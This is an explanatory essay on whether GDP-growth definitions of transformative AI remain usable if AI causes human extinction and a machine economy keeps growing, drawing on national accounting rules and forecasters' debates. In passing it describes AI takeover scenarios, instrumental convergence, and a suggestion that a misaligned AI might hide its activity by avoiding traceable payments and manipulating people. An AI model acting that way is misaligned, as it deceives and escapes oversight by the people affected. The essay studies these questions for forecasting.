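# Can GDP growth after human extinction still be used to forecast transformative AI?

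## Economic output, growth rates and the definition of transformative AI

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker and writer on AI. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab explains that he had in mind a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolutions but much faster. The definition specifies the size and speed of the change but not what the AI can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by its capabilities, as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

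Forecasters need an observable measure to date transformative AI, and many use the growth of the world economy. World output now grows by about 3% a year, and the usual threshold for transformative AI is 30%. But AI might end human control, or human life, before growth speeds up, so the forecast might date an event that no human is alive to see. One reply is that output would still grow very fast eventually, even if only AI systems remained to measure it. Whether this reply works depends a good deal on how economists define output and growth.

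### What GDP measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the combined GDP of all countries.

A good is final if it goes to its end user. Macmillan's *Gross Domestic Product*, a chapter of an economics textbook, contrasts a consumer's new car with an intermediate good, the steel that the carmaker bought to build it. Suppose the steel cost $5,000 and the car sells for $30,000. GDP rises by $30,000, not $35,000, because the car's price already includes the steel. The *Glossary* of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, notes that adding up what each producer contributes beyond the inputs it uses up gives the same total. Here the steelmaker contributes $5,000 (if it bought no inputs) and the carmaker $25,000.

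The best-known way to calculate GDP is by spending. BEA (2025) gives the textbook formula C + I + G + X − M, where C is consumption by people, I is investment by businesses, G is purchases by government, and X − M is exports minus imports. For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel, which leaves the first three. Investment includes machines that firms buy and keep for years, which count as final goods even though their only purpose is to make other things. A factory's new robot therefore adds to GDP, while the electricity that runs it is an intermediate good and is not counted separately.

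### Real growth

Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so inflation raises it even if output stays the same. Macmillan's *Calculating Real GDP*, from the same textbook, describes an economy of apples and oranges in which nominal GDP grows by 50%, but output valued at the first year's prices grows by only 15%. The 15% is real growth, which is what forecasters of transformative AI mean when they speak of 30% growth.

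How to add apples to oranges is less obvious when their relative prices change. In *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (NIPA stands for the US national accounts), the economist Charles Jones (2002) imagines an economy that makes only computers and oranges, where people always spend half their income on each. Every year the economy makes 10% more computers and the same number of oranges. Real growth is then 5%, half of 10% plus half of zero.

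The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the general rule for consumption goods as a weighted average:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and sᵢ is the share of all spending that goes to it. If a good takes 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth. For total growth to reach the 30% threshold in Jones's economy, with orange output constant, computer output would have to grow by 60 to 70% a year, depending on the exact formula. A fast-growing industry adds little to total growth unless people spend a large share of their income on its products.

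Growth rates have to be weighted by current spending shares. Until 1996 American statisticians valued all output at the prices of one base year. In Jones's economy, that method makes measured growth rise towards 10%, because oranges become a tiny share of output at the old prices, though people still spend half their income on them. Karl Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 using several base years. It was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The last figure would put US growth above the 30% mark, which is not credible. The distortion arises because quantities tend to grow fastest for goods whose prices fall fastest, such as computers, and old prices give those goods more weight than their current share of spending.

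Statisticians now avoid most of this with a chain index. BEA calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring years using weights from those two years only, then links the annual rates into a series.

### Doubling times

Steady growth compounds, so differences between growth rates affect output more over time than the rates suggest. Output that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

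| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 1.01 |
| 1% | 70 years | 1.10 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. At 30% a year, it doubles in less than three years and grows about 700-fold in 25 years.

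The rows for 19% and 100% matter because some writers state their thresholds as doubling times. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, does this for takeoff, the transition from AI with modest effects to AI with overwhelming ones. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and fast if it does not.

### Three growth-based definitions

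The most influential definition is Ajeya Cotra's, from the draft report that includes *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra starts from the Industrial Revolution, when growth in gross world product rose from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to roughly 1% after 1850, according to a passage that the user nostramus quotes in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. By analogy, Cotra defines transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy". The world economy now grows at 2 to 3% a year, so the software must raise growth to 20 to 30%. Cotra adds that the economy would then more than double within four years.

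Cotra's definition includes a bracketed assumption that the software is used everywhere it would be profitable, so the growth is hypothetical. An AI system could meet the definition in a year when measured output grew by 3%, because governments had banned it from most workplaces or firms had not yet installed it. People who repeat the definition tend to omit this assumption. For example, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Cotra also worked, defines transformative AI as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20 to 30% a year.

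Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, uses actual growth. *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) dates transformative AI to the first year in which GWP grows by more than 30% "as measured from a prior peak, or an event of comparable significance". Under this definition, delays in deploying AI push back the date, and Barnett expected at the time that regulation would delay it by three to ten years. The closing phrase makes the definition much looser, because someone has to judge what is comparable, and an AI-caused catastrophe might well qualify without any growth. Barnett also warns that AI could be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it can raise growth above 30%.

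*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the economic arguments from the research group Epoch AI, gives the most precise definition. It defines explosive growth, the outcome it assesses, as a year in which real GWP exceeds 130% of its maximum over all previous years. Output must be measured by statistical agencies working under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies. For example, the agencies must take new products into account and sample prices often enough.

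| | Growth required | Measured against | Actual or hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Tenfold acceleration, to 20–30% a year | Growth before the AI | Hypothetical: AI in use wherever it is profitable |
| Barnett | More than 30% in a year, or a comparable event | An earlier peak in GWP | Actual |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | More than 30% in a year | The highest GWP of any earlier year | Actual, in the figures of statistical agencies |

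Only Cotra's definition specifies what causes the growth, so a boom from cheap fusion power would pass the numerical test in the other two. Few forecasters worry about this. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, considers fusion, space mining and 3D printing, and thinks it unlikely that any of them will speed up the world economy within about twenty years.

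### The previous-peak rule

Barnett's "prior peak" and Erdil and Besiroglu's "maximum value over all previous years" do the same work. If Y is real GWP, the condition for year t is that

Yₜ > 1.3 × (the highest Y of any earlier year).

When the economy grows every year, last year's output is always the record, so requiring output to exceed the record by more than 30% is the same as requiring annual growth of more than 30%. The two conditions differ after a crash. Suppose a disaster cuts world output from 100 to 60, and a year later people have reopened enough factories and ports to raise it to 84. Output has grown by 40% in a year, but nobody has invented anything and the world is still poorer than it was before the disaster. Erdil and Besiroglu say they chose their definition partly to exclude this case. Their definition requires output to pass 130, so an economy that climbs back to 100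 and resumes its old 3% growth will never meet it.

But if the economy keeps growing fast, the rule only delays the date. If output keeps rising by 40% a year after the crash, from 84 to 118 and then to 165, the year it reaches 118 fails the condition because 118 is only 18% above the old record of 100. The next year passes because 165 is 40% above the new record of 118. A deeper fall means a longer delay. An economy that lost 99% of its output and then grew at 30% a year would need about eighteen years to regain its old peak, and could meet the condition soon after that.

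Metaculus used the rule in a 2020 forecasting question, which asked for the first year in which the world's real GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. A related question on the site uses a threshold of 25%. Neither number comes from a theory, and 30% is best read as a round figure for ten times the current growth rate.

### Why forecasters use growth as a marker

Because a growth rate is a number, two people who disagree about AI can agree on what would resolve their disagreement, and can bet on it. Economists also know how to model growth. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell writes that AI's effect on GDP is much more concrete to predict than its effect on the value of the future, which is what many people asking about GDP really want to know. Trammell thinks the two effects are less closely linked than forecasters tend to assume.

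Growth is also a general measure, so a forecaster who uses it does not have to guess whether AI will matter most in laboratories, factories or offices. A large enough success in any of them should raise output. Definitions that list abilities go out of date as systems acquire some of them but not others.

The third attraction of the definition, and the practical one for Open Philanthropy, is that it allows economic history to be used as evidence about AI. That history consists of two hundred years of economic statistics and some much less reliable estimates for earlier millennia. Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong grounds to call that too high. If there were good reason to expect 3% growth until 2100, there would also be good reason to expect no transformative AI this century, at least if the condition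 about profitable use is left out of Cotra's definition.

Output per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years, with no sign of speeding up, but over the longer run growth has accelerated. On Davidson's figures, growth in gross world product took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A naive extrapolation puts the next tenfold rise, to 30%, within a few decades. Davidson gave some weight to both trends and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Such growth would be unprecedented. The fastest sustained growth that Trammell cites is the roughly 10% a year that several East Asian countries managed for long stretches of the last century, while catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

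Kokotajlo objects that growth is an effect of AI, and possibly a late one. People concerned with safety need to predict the point of no return, when they will have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo thinks this could easily come years before output starts to accelerate.

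## The argument that fast growth would still come after human extinction

Under Kokotajlo's objection, people may still be alive to measure fast growth when it comes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to become superintelligent very suddenly, doubts that they will be. He thinks the world economy may well grow at its ordinary pace until an AI kills everyone. No statistical office would then record a year of 30% growth, so a definition based on growth would seem to imply that transformative AI never arrived, even though AI had caused human extinction.

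One reply is that fast growth would still come, but later and with no humans left to see it. People have mostly made this point in passing. An early explicit version appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's account of a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Alexander writes that if AI is transformative, output will grow extremely fast at some point, even if this is only "GDP as measured by AIs, after humans have been wiped out". He is summarising Christiano here, but he added the remark about AIs himself. Christiano's own formula about doubling times does not include who measures output.

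Yudkowsky had considered a similar case during the debate, in September 2021, in which an AI transforms the solar system in a few days and this counts as the first year in which world output doubles. Even then, Yudkowsky expected no four-year doubling to come before it. So the two could agree to count growth after extinction and still disagree about takeoff.

None of them developed the idea into a full argument. It needs five premises, of which the fourth and fifth are supposed to follow from the ones before:

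1. AI that can replace human labour makes very fast growth possible, whoever controls it.
2. Whoever controls it, whether people or the AI systems themselves, will use it that way.
3. Output can be defined with no people.
4. So output crosses the growth threshold whether or not people survive.
5. So the date of the crossing tells us about the date of transformative AI.

### The case for each premise

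The claim that AI makes fast growth possible comes from growth theory. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain that human work now limits growth, so economies grow mainly because technology makes each worker more productive. Once machines can do all the work, growth depends instead on how fast the economy can build computers and robots. The stock of computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30% a year, and they think economic growth could rise towards that rate. That would be about ten times today's growth, though only the top of the range reaches the usual threshold. In their review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Growth through automation does not require the machines' owners to be human.

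Growiec and Prettner use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis to explain why an AI that had taken over would want a bigger economy. According to this thesis, an AI with any open-ended final goal will also want to preserve itself, acquire resources, become more efficient and improve its technology, because all of these help it achieve the goal. For example, an AI needs mines and power stations whether it wants to make as many paperclips as possible or prove as many theorems as possible.

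The thesis is weaker for goals that are not open-ended, and some goals would give an AI reason not to pursue growth. Kokotajlo mentions an AI whose goal is to minimise something and which decides that blowing up the world is the best way to do so. People might also use their control of AI to limit growth by law.

The premise that output can be defined without people is the least settled. Alexander thinks growth will probably work as a measure, provided someone finds a way to price what AI systems make for their own purposes. Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, treats human GDP and AI GDP as separate measures that could move very differently.

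Even if all three premises hold, the fourth does not quite follow. They concern AI that can replace human labour, but an AI might be able to kill people long before it could replace them. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone. The power stations soon run out of fuel, the computers stop, and the world economy never grows again. Growiec and Prettner analyse only extinction after an AI takeover, which leaves out such accidents and misuse. The fourth premise therefore holds only if the AI systems that outlive people can maintain and expand an economy by themselves.

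If a machine economy started from a few data centres and robot factories, its GDP would be far below the human peak, so the previous-peak rule could delay the crossing by many years.

### Growth, extinction or both

Writers on AI and economics often treat fast growth and extinction as alternatives. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, calls transformative AI a filter for human civilisation, which will "either strongly accelerate its growth, or vanish". O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, plot five possible paths for world GDP per person up to 2050, with separate paths for "Intelligence explosion" and "Human extinction".

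Human civilisation cannot grow once it has vanished, but world output could accelerate either before or after people die out.

| What happens | Does output cross the threshold? | Do people see it cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, and people survive | Yes | Yes |
| Fast growth, then extinction | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction, then fast growth by machines | Yes | No |
| Extinction, and no lasting machine economy | No | No |

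Growiec's later work with Prettner allows for years of very fast growth before extinction. In their scenarios, a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, may kill everyone as soon as it takes over. But extinction may also come later, through a random event or because the AI has acquired a new capability.

The better framing depends on the question. Growiec and Prettner ask how much people should be willing to pay to avoid extinction, and for that purpose a machine economy without people is worth no more to humanity than an empty planet. A forecaster dating transformative AI has to distinguish the two, because output crosses the threshold only in the machine economy. The argument for counting growth after extinction therefore works only if extinction is unlikely to leave an empty planet.

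Framing the future as either utopia or extinction also leaves out milder outcomes, such as moderately faster growth with people still in charge. According to a *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, whose definitions appear above, both question this framing.

### What "eventually" implies

Let T be the year in which transformative AI arrives, in the sense of AI that can replace human labour, and G the year in which output crosses the threshold. The fourth premise says that if there is a T, there is also a G, and that

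T ≤ G.

The argument sets no upper limit on the gap between the arrival of transformative AI and fast growth. If fast growth never came, that would imply transformative AI had never arrived, but nobody can observe that fast growth will never come. Slow growth up to now is compatible with fast growth starting in 2030 or in 2300, so it cannot refute the claim that fast growth would eventually follow.

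Claims with dates, however, require growth to speed up soon after transformative AI arrives. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson infers that if growth stays at 3% until 2100, there will be no transformative AI this century. But if AI that could do all human work arrived in 2095 and the economy took ten years to respond, growth could stay at 3% until 2100 and the conclusion would still be false.

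In the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, Barnett asks whether world GDP will grow by at least 30% in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI. When 165 people had made forecasts, their median probability of a yes was 57%. Many of them evidently thought that growth might take longer than fifteen years to reach 30%, or never reach it.

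A limit on the gap also lets slow growth count as evidence before the deadline. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some existing AI system is transformative. The forecaster also thinks output has an 80% chance of crossing the threshold within five years if the system is transformative, and no chance otherwise. If five years pass without a crossing, the forecaster should lower the probability that the system was transformative from 50% to about 17%. Someone who says only that growth will come eventually can't make this update, because they have assigned no probability to growth within those five years.

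The missing limit also separates the fourth premise from the fifth. If only AI could cause 30% growth, reaching that rate in 2050 would show that transformative AI had arrived by then, but not whether it had arrived in 2049 or 2030. To work back from G to T, a forecaster has to know roughly how long the gap between them is, and none of the other premises provides this information.

In December 2022, Barnett's median date for the crossing, or an event of comparable significance, was 2047. Without delays it would have been about 2037, but Barnett added a decade to allow for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and the chance that the whole model was wrong. Most of these have little to do with when AI becomes capable of the work.

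### Warning sign, forecast target and definition

Whether growth after extinction is useful depends on what a forecaster uses it for. It cannot serve as a warning sign, because a warning has to come early enough for people to act on it. Alexander explains why the timing matters to the debate on takeoff. If growth speeds up gradually, people will see that something enormous is happening while they can still test weaker AI systems and persuade governments to prepare. If it speeds up suddenly, they will have to prepare without that signal. Alexander also points out that the worlds Christiano and Yudkowsky predict look the same until everyone is dead, so ordinary growth before then is not reassuring.

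GDP growth can also fail to reflect changes already under way. The newsletter Import AI quotes researchers who find that revenue from AI rises only moderately, because the price of a given level of AI capability falls almost as fast as output rises. The newsletter warns that if statisticians cannot measure the change, people may be surprised in a way that is hard to recover from.

A forecast target is meant to give people something definite to predict and let others check the prediction. Growth after extinction is definite if output can be defined without people, but nobody would be left to check the prediction. The terms of a *growth bet* (2026) on the American economy, posted on the economist Benjamin Moll's website, give an example of a checkable target. The bet uses the official series for real GDP per person, measures growth from the previous peak, and counts only human beings in the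 population, so after extinction the calculation would require dividing by zero.

Forecasters also have little reason to think hard about outcomes they will not live to see. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic about human survival, since nobody will care about lost points after extinction. Forecasters have the same weak incentive to be accurate about what machines will produce afterwards.

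In December 2022, a reader commenting on the post that gave the 2047 date suggested that Barnett forecast when AI would become an existential risk instead of forecasting GDP. The reader argued that risk was what people really cared about, and that GDP brought in economic complications that did not necessarily change the odds of a catastrophe. Barnett agreed that risk was probably more important to forecast, but thought that AI might take over human institutions slowly, which would make it hard to date the loss of human control. Barnett called predicting GDP growth "the easy way out of this problem", though not an ideal one.

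Barnett's answer is a good reason to use a numerical threshold, but it only weakly supports this one. The year in which output passes 130% of its old record is definite however gradually people lose control, but it may be far from the years in which they lose it. Barnett knew this. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* two years earlier, Barnett had added to Kokotajlo's case by pointing out that major new technologies can lower output at first, while firms pay to adopt them.

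Growth after extinction is most useful for defining transformative AI, because a definition can be correct even if nobody is left to apply it. An AI that killed everyone and then built an economy a thousand times larger than ours would rightly count as transformative. But the three definitions described earlier do not rely on growth after extinction. Cotra's definition counts hypothetical growth, so an AI able to cause that growth would qualify as soon as it existed, even if it killed everyone before any growth occurred. Barnett's definition accepts a comparable event instead of growth, and in the same comments Barnett named human extinction as an event that would meet the bar, so no machine economy has to follow.

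Erdil and Besiroglu require actual growth, as measured by statistical agencies. Unless AI systems chose to run such agencies, even enormous output after extinction would not count. Counting it would require replacing the agencies' figures with a measure of output that makes sense when there are no people to buy anything.

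## What GDP counts, and whether it can be defined without people

Statistical agencies follow a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA), and some of its rules presuppose people. The United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 edition, defines production as an activity that an institutional unit controls and takes responsibility for. An institutional unit is a body that can own things and owe money, such as a household, a company or a government. A purely natural process "without any human involvement or direction" is not production. For example, fish farming counts as production, but the growth of wild fish stocks in international waters does not.

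A robot factory that keeps running after everyone has died falls between the two, since no person directs it but it is not a natural process either. One could argue that the AI in charge is an institutional unit, because it controls the factory and decides what happens to the products. But ownership and debt are legal relations, and no court would remain to enforce them unless the AI systems set up something similar.

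### Final goods and their users

The distinction between final and intermediate goods also depends on people. Korinek made this point in a review of Davidson's report. When asked whether 30% growth was the right thing to ask about, Korinek first replied, "growth in what?" In this account, a final good is either something people consume or a capital good that helps to produce what they consume. Building a server farm adds to GDP, as installing a factory robot does, but the electricity and maintenance that an AI system uses there are intermediate goods.

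This makes sense for an AI that works for people, because the price of its services includes the cost of its electricity. It matters more when an AI uses resources for its own purposes. Suppose a data centre buys $80 million of electricity and $20 million of maintenance in a year, and its AI does nothing but play chess against itself. If the two suppliers bought no inputs, they add $100 million of value. The data centre sold nothing, so its value added is minus $100 million, and the total is zero. If statisticians treated the AI as a consumer, the electricity and maintenance would be final goods, and GDP would be $100 million higher.

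Demand from AI could even lower real human GDP by driving up the prices of energy and other scarce resources that people need. Korinek considers it a central scenario that AI takes off while human GDP more or less stagnates.

The official rules on investment are looser than Korinek's summary of them. In the *Production account* chapter, the United Nations describes goods as things that satisfy the needs of households or the community, or that producers use to make other goods and services. Those other goods and services do not have to end up serving a person. Goods and software that a producer makes and keeps as its own capital also count, so a company whose robots only ever build more robots adds to GDP. This helps the argument for counting growth after extinction, because a machine economy that grows by building computers and robots would consist largely of investment. A United Nations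 glossary, however, defines consumption as using goods up either in production or "for the direct satisfaction of human needs or wants", which rules out an AI's chess.

### The two islands

Korinek explains the difference between human GDP and AI GDP with a story about two islands that trade with each other. People live on one island and sell simple goods such as oil, and their technology hardly changes. AI systems live on the other and sell services, and their technology doubles every year. These services amaze the people but make up only a small part of what they buy, and energy costs them more every year. The people can see only their own island, so the human GDP they calculate rises modestly, while the AI GDP that the AI systems calculate almost doubles every year. Korinek thinks this could go on indefinitely.

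Suppose AI services always take 5% of human spending, their quantity doubles every year, and people get the same amount of everything else. By the weighted-average formula, human GDP grows by 5% of 100%, or 5% a year. The chain index that American statisticians use would give a little under 4%. AI GDP grows by about 100% a year. After ten years, human GDP is about 1.6 times its starting level, and AI GDP is about a thousand times its starting level. For human GDP to grow by 30% a year, AI services would have to take roughly a third of human spending.

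Since the islands trade, they share a set of prices, and an outside observer could add up the final purchases on both. If AI systems made 10% of these purchases, combined output would grow by 14.5% a year (10% of 100% plus 90% of 5%). Combined growth would pass 30% once the AI systems' share exceeded about 26%.

If a forecaster counts what AI systems buy for themselves after human extinction, there is no good reason to leave it out while people are alive. Output could then cross the threshold in a year when everyone is alive and official human GDP grows by 5%. The forecaster would have changed the definition for every scenario, including those in which people survive.

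### A model that treats people and machines alike

In conventional economics, people absorb consumption goods and supply labour, while machines absorb investment goods and supply capital services. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes both as "entities" that absorb goods to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply work. In an interview for the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek compares the food people consume with the electricity machines absorb.

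In its simple form, the model says that

Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

Here Xʰ is everything people absorb, Xᵐ is everything machines absorb, and the two add up to total output Y. The function F gives the output the economy can produce from human work Lʰ, machine work Lᵐ and a resource in fixed supply, T, such as land or energy. Aʰ and Aᵐ measure how productive each kind of work is. The numbers of people and machines change each period according to growth functions, which can depend on how much each group absorbs.

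In Korinek's model, unproductive machines compete with people for resources, so supporting more machines means supporting fewer people. More productive machines can make enough for the economy to support more people than it could without them. The model also allows an economy of machines alone. If the terms for people are set to zero, machines absorb all output, and the economy can continue as long as they produce enough to maintain and replace themselves. The machines do not have to be conscious, and they can acquire resources through property rights or by force.

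Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applies this division to the US national accounts for 2018. Out of a GDP of $20.4 trillion, people absorbed $13.9 trillion as consumption (68%) and machines absorbed $3.6 trillion as investment (18%). People and machines shared the $3.5 trillion of government spending (17%). The shares add up to more than 100% because the United States imports more than it exports. Korinek thinks the machine share is much too low, because companies record most of what AI systems absorb as intermediate spending. But investment also includes new houses, which are for people.

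If people died out, the 68% would disappear, while AI GDP would continue. Whether any human GDP remained would depend on how strictly one reads the rules. If a server farm counts as investment only because it will eventually serve people, human GDP would be zero. If it counts even when it will never serve people, some investment might remain, but calling it human GDP would make little sense.

A more recent paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), gives growth rates for such an economy. In its model, an AI owns all capital, spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on a tax on the AI's capital. If they discount the future at about 4% a year, the best tax rate for them is also about 4%. In one example, capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax, but people would have nothing to live on. With the tax, capital grows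 by about 15% a year, and so does human consumption, because people receive a constant fraction of the capital. Human GDP and AI GDP can therefore grow together if people keep a claim on the AI's income.

The model assumes that the economy makes a single good, which either people or the AI can use. Growiec and Prettner make a similar assumption in their scenario of an AI that does not care about people. Before the takeover, output goes to human consumption and investment. Afterwards the same equation applies, but something the AI wants, such as paperclips or the words of a never-ending novel, replaces human consumption. Output before and after extinction is easy to compare in the model because a unit of output can become either food or paperclips.

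Real economies produce many goods, and a food factory cannot just switch to making paperclips. The 2019 version of Korinek's model allows for this by making output, Y, a list of quantities, one for each good. Supply and demand must balance for every good. One can use the model to show that a machine economy is possible without expressing its output as a single number.

### Comparing output before and after extinction

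Calculating GDP as a single number requires prices, and human extinction changes who is buying. Trammell assumes that people have common preferences when introducing the weighted-average formula for real growth. A reader commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that statisticians can compare prices over time because new technology has so far left human behaviour much the same.

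Suppose that in the last year before human extinction, people buy $90 trillion of food and $10 trillion of computers. The next year, machines produce three times as many computers and no food. At the last human prices, output falls from $100 trillion to $30 trillion. But the AI has no use for food, so at its valuations only the computers count, and output has tripled. American statisticians would take the geometric mean of the two ratios of new output to old, which is √(0.3 × 3), or about 0.95, a fall of about 5%.

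The previous-peak rule needs one of these figures. If the machine economy grows by 40% a year from then on, the rule gives these dates:

| Prices used for the year of extinction | Output in the first machine year (last human year = 100) | When output crosses the 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Last human prices | 30 | Sixth machine year |
| The AI's valuations | 300 | First machine year |
| Geometric mean of the two | 95 | Second machine year |

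The same events can therefore place the crossing anywhere from the first year to the sixth, depending on whose prices are used. At the AI's prices, growth is explosive even in the year everyone dies. If people and the AI had no goods in common, output would fall to zero at human prices and rise infinitely at the AI's.

The geometric mean works well in ordinary years because the two sets of prices give similar growth figures. When one gives a fall of 70% and the other a rise of 200%, their mean is not a meaningful measure of the change in output. Chaining doesn't help, because a chain index still has to compare the last human year with the first machine year.

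The problem is worst if extinction comes suddenly, in an economy that still mainly serves people. Yudkowsky expects this case, and it is the one in which a forecaster most needs growth after extinction to count. The problem would be much smaller if AI systems already made 95% of all final purchases before people died out, because market prices would already mostly reflect demand from AI systems and little would change in the year of extinction.

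### Human prices, AI valuations and energy

People would already have recorded the last human prices, and using them would measure the machine economy on the same scale as the human peak it has to exceed. But these prices would become less and less useful, because old prices can badly exaggerate growth when computers become cheaper, as Whelan's calculation for 1998 showed. A machine economy that produced vast numbers of computers could cross the threshold at human prices long after computers had lost most of their value to the machines.

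Korinek's AI GDP requires the AI systems' own valuations, which avoid this problem. If many AI systems trade with one another, their market prices provide these valuations. Korinek notes that the things people use take more human labour to produce than the things machines use. The machines' basket of goods therefore gets cheaper faster, which may make real growth look faster when it is measured with that basket. Korinek suggests that this may already be happening.

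These valuations become a problem when applied to the human peak. An AI that wants only computers would value the old economy at $10 trillion in the example above, while an AI that also had a use for food would value it at more. If two such AIs killed everyone on the same day and built identical machine economies, transformative AI would have arrived in different years because the AIs wanted different things, which few forecasters would accept.

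GDP depends on prices, even though it was never meant to measure what is good for people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls GDP "a production account, not a theory of value", and points out that it includes repairs after a cyberattack but largely leaves out unpaid care. The United Nations also says that national accounts are not mainly a measure of well-being. But a production account still has to add food to computers, and it does this using prices that depend partly on what buyers want.

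A forecaster could avoid the need for buyers by replacing GDP with a physical quantity, such as the energy an economy uses. Energy has the same meaning before and after extinction, and the forecaster could require its use to exceed 130% of the previous peak. This would give a definite date, but energy use can change differently from production. An AI that doubled the efficiency of its chips every year on a fixed supply of electricity would show no growth, while one that wasted electricity could cross the threshold without producing anything more. Counting computers or tonnes of steel has similar problems. If every quantity grew at the same rate, the choice of quantity would not affect the measured growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses physical relations between industries to work out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. But the mix of goods would change abruptly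 at extinction, so the peak reached under humans would still be hard to compare with later production.

The most defensible choice is probably to use the last human prices only for the year of extinction and the AI systems' valuations for growth after that. In the example, output would start at 30 and then grow at the rate calculated from those valuations. This keeps the human peak at its full size without using old prices for decades. It is still a convention, and it works badly for goods that people never bought and so never priced.

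If the machine economy keeps growing by more than 30% a year, a lower starting point only delays when output crosses the threshold. The choice of prices therefore matters little for the claim that output would eventually cross it, but a great deal for a forecast of when it would do so.

### A single AI, and work without payment

Market prices would not exist if one AI controlled everything, because it would move ore from a mine to a factory without buying or selling it. Growiec and Prettner treat control by a single AI as their main takeover scenario. Software can be copied perfectly at no cost, so one AI could run on all available hardware. Even if several systems existed at first, small differences between them would probably grow as each improved itself, until one dominated.

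Economists have a substitute for market prices in this situation. An AI that pursues a goal efficiently makes trade-offs that imply a "shadow price" for each good, the amount by which one more unit would help it achieve the goal. If an extra tonne of steel helps as much as two extra tonnes of copper, steel has twice the shadow price. With shadow prices, one could in principle calculate AI GDP for a single AI as precisely as for a market. But nobody outside the AI could observe its shadow prices, and the AI might never write them down. An AI with inconsistent goals might not have a stable set of shadow prices.

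Payments could also be missing while people are alive. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader suggests that a misaligned AI might build nanobots without noticeably affecting GWP. The AI might avoid payments because they are traceable, and manipulate people into helping it for free. Kokotajlo agreed. Physical output might then grow very fast while official figures showed nothing unusual.

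GDP leaves out most services that households produce for themselves, such as cooking and childcare. The United Nations gives several reasons, including that these services have little effect on the rest of the economy and usually have no market price. Most of the thinking an AI did for its own purposes would fit that description. But GDP does include goods that households produce for themselves, such as electricity from their own solar panels, even though nobody pays for them.

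How much an AI's activity added to GDP would depend on whether statisticians treated it as a household or a company, even if the activity was physically identical. If it were a household, the electricity it generated and used would count as consumption and add to GDP, but software it wrote for itself would not. If it were a company, the electricity would be an intermediate good, which adds nothing to GDP on its own, but the software could count as investment.

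### The statistical agencies

Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires that statistical agencies produce the figures, which settles these disputes in ordinary times. People may disagree about how to value a free online service, for example, but they can look up what the agency decided. After extinction, the requirement has no obvious meaning and several possible interpretations.

On the strict reading, a machine economy crosses the threshold only if AI systems collect statistics. A society of many AI systems that traded and paid taxes might want GDP figures for some of the reasons governments do now. A single AI would have little use for them, since it could consult its own records of every mine and factory. If the two economies were equally large, it would be odd to call AI transformative only in the first case.

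On a looser reading, growth counts if a competent agency would have measured it. This removes the odd result, but the imaginary agency needs rules. The United Nations says the 2025 SNA keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition. An agency that followed the 2025 edition would have to decide for itself whether an AI can be an institutional unit, whether an AI can consume, and which prices to use in the year people died out. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition would then depend on hypothetical figures, as Cotra's depends on hypothetical growth, and would lose much of the precision that set it apart.

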